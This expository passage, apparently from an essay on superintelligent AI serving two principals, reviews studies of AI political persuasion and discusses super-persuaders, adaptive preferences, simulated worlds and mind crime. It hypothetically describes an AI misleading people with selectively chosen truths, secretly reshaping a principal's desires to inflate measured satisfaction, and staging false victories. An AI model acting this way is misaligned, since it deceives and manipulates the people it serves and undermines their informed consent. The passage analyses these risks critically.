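The Habermas Machine's training rewarded statements that people endorsed, and the changes of mind were a side effect. A servant could also try to change minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested how persuasive AI can be, using 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Bigger models weren't necessarily much more persuasive. Extra training could make very small models as persuasive as huge commercial ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

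Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Arguments packed with information worked best, but the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate (LSE, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, 2025). So if Alice tells the servant to persuade Bob by whatever means works best, she may be telling it to mislead him.

AI can also influence people who have already chosen a side. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) describes experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which a model argued for one of the two leading candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that in the American experiment, a conversation of about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

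*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with ordinary campaign advertising. In the first of its two experiments, 12,988 people talked to a chatbot, watched a political advertisement, or saw nothing political (an unrelated video or a blank page). The table shows how far each treatment moved opinion in the intended direction, compared with the people who saw nothing political.

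| Position argued for | AI conversation | Campaign advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Let illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents | 20.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Don't raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 13.6 points | 5.9 points |

The points are percentage points in the share of people who took that position. Chen and colleagues took the advertisement figure for the minimum wage from an earlier experiment and adjusted it to match their own participants. In a typical conversation, the person typed 68 words and the chatbot 614. Chen and colleagues measured opinions straight afterwards, so these results don't show how long the changes lasted.

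A principal would talk to the servant far more often than that. If each conversation had a 20% chance of changing Bob's mind, ten would have an 89% chance. This calculation is too simple, because someone who resists the first argument will probably be harder to move with the next. But a superintelligence would know Bob much better than a chatbot knows a stranger, and it could wait years for the right moment.

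### When consent stops meaning much

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any position or deal unless that person had similarly powerful AI to help them. They think that both sides' free agreement, which is usually enough for us to accept a deal as fair, would no longer be enough if such an AI existed.

Suppose half the deals that Alice might offer Bob are good for him. On his own, he accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so a deal he accepts has an 82% chance of being good for him. If a super-persuader can get him to accept 99% of both kinds, that chance drops to 50%, the same as for any deal Alice might offer.

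Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" approved the deal on their behalf. Bob would need an adviser that Alice couldn't command, which rules out the servant they share. His adviser would also have to be nearly as capable as the servant, or the servant might persuade the adviser too.

Alice and Bob could instead let the servant inform them but not persuade them. But the servant would still choose which facts to mention, and a series of true statements can leave a false impression. Shulman describes checking for this in journalism by testing whether an article leaves readers with more accurate beliefs about questions whose answers are known. Bob could test the servant's advice the same way, but this works less well for advice about what he should value, because there may be no known answer to check against.

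### Wants that shrink to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to discuss people who unknowingly adjust their wants to what they can get. If the servant closes the river and Bob gradually stops caring about fishing, he may be content. Elster would still ask whether Bob lost interest only because he couldn't fish.

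One test is to reopen the river. If Bob takes up fishing again, the closure had probably suppressed his interest. If he has discovered pottery and never goes back, he may have learned something about himself. The test could miss a super-persuader's work, though, because a thorough enough change would outlast the closure.

Reducing what people want also distorts any measure of how satisfied they are. Half a cake gives Bob two thirds of the satisfaction he would get from a whole one. If the servant convinces him that the second half would be worth nothing, his measured satisfaction rises to 100%, though he still has only half a cake. A servant ordered to satisfy both principals as fully as possible might find it much easier to change Bob's mind than to provide more cake.

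Elster distinguished this from deliberately shaping one's own character. Bob might be tired of envying Alice and ask the servant to help him stop. The change would then be one he wanted, and the result could satisfy him even though he still came second. This approach might suit quarrels over rank especially well, since many people dislike their own envy. But Alice could reasonably object if Bob used the same method to become more stubborn before a negotiation.

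To judge which changes are acceptable, it helps to ask what Bob would have said about them beforehand. We can't rely on his approval afterwards, since successfully changing his mind tends to produce it.

| What the servant does | What Bob would say beforehand | What Bob says afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shows him that the dam won't harm the salmon | He wants to know | He is glad to know |
| Helps him stop envying Alice, at his request | He agrees | He is glad he asked |
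| Secretly talks him out of liking fishing | He objects | He doesn't miss it |
| Secretly gives him a false victory over Alice | He objects | He thinks he has won |

The first two changes give Bob something he wanted, while the last two only stop him complaining. Education is harder to classify, because Bob may not understand what he is agreeing to until he has changed. The servant could change him in small steps and let him stop after each one, but he could accept every step and still end up with beliefs or desires he would have refused at the start.

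### A private world for each principal

The false victory in the table resembles a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He expected people to refuse it because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If Alice wants to have saved the salmon, a convincing dream about healthy fish won't satisfy her. A dream about a big catch might satisfy Bob if all he wants is the thrill.

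The servant could build Alice and Bob separate simulated worlds, each filled with new people to live among, and tell them the worlds were simulated. Each principal could be the most important person in their own world, and neither would have to give way to the other. Friends who wanted the same things could share a world. Even people who would rather settle their differences in the real valley might accept such worlds if negotiations failed.

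A private world would not satisfy a principal who wanted to beat a particular rival. Alice might enjoy ruling a simulated valley for a while, but then remember that the real Bob had never admitted defeat. The servant could offer her a copy of Bob, but he might refuse permission. Using a lookalike instead might not avoid the need for his permission, because one that thought and felt enough like him would arguably be a copy.

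The other inhabitants matter too. Suppose Bob wants people to order about, and the servant creates a thousand simulated subordinates for him. If they have feelings, they are his victims. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "mind crime" for computations that are morally wrong because of what happens inside them, such as the mistreatment of a conscious digital mind. Mind crime would be easy to overlook, because the victims might exist inside a processor with no way to show distress.

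The servant could create subordinates who felt nothing, if Bob were content with that. It might also create conscious ones who liked serving him. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be possible to design a mind as intelligent as a human that has no interest in being free. Forethought is more worried about this, and points out that beings who never complain, and even enjoy their servitude, might still be in a bad situation. Alice could therefore object to Bob's world even if everyone in it were cheerful.

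The servant could deal with objections like Alice's in two stages. It would first give each principal the best private world it could, ignoring what each wanted for the other's world. The principals could then trade promises to give up whatever disgusted the other, as they might with fishing and the Sunday market. But if Bob badly wants to keep his subordinates, the first stage already lets him, and Alice may have nothing he would accept in return for giving them up.

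Someone also has to run the real valley. If Alice moves into her private world while Bob stays outside, he could order the servant to change her world or switch it off. She would need to keep her veto over the servant's orders and come out from time to time to check that nothing had changed. If her world was so good that she forgot the valley, Bob could get everything he wanted in the valley just by waiting.
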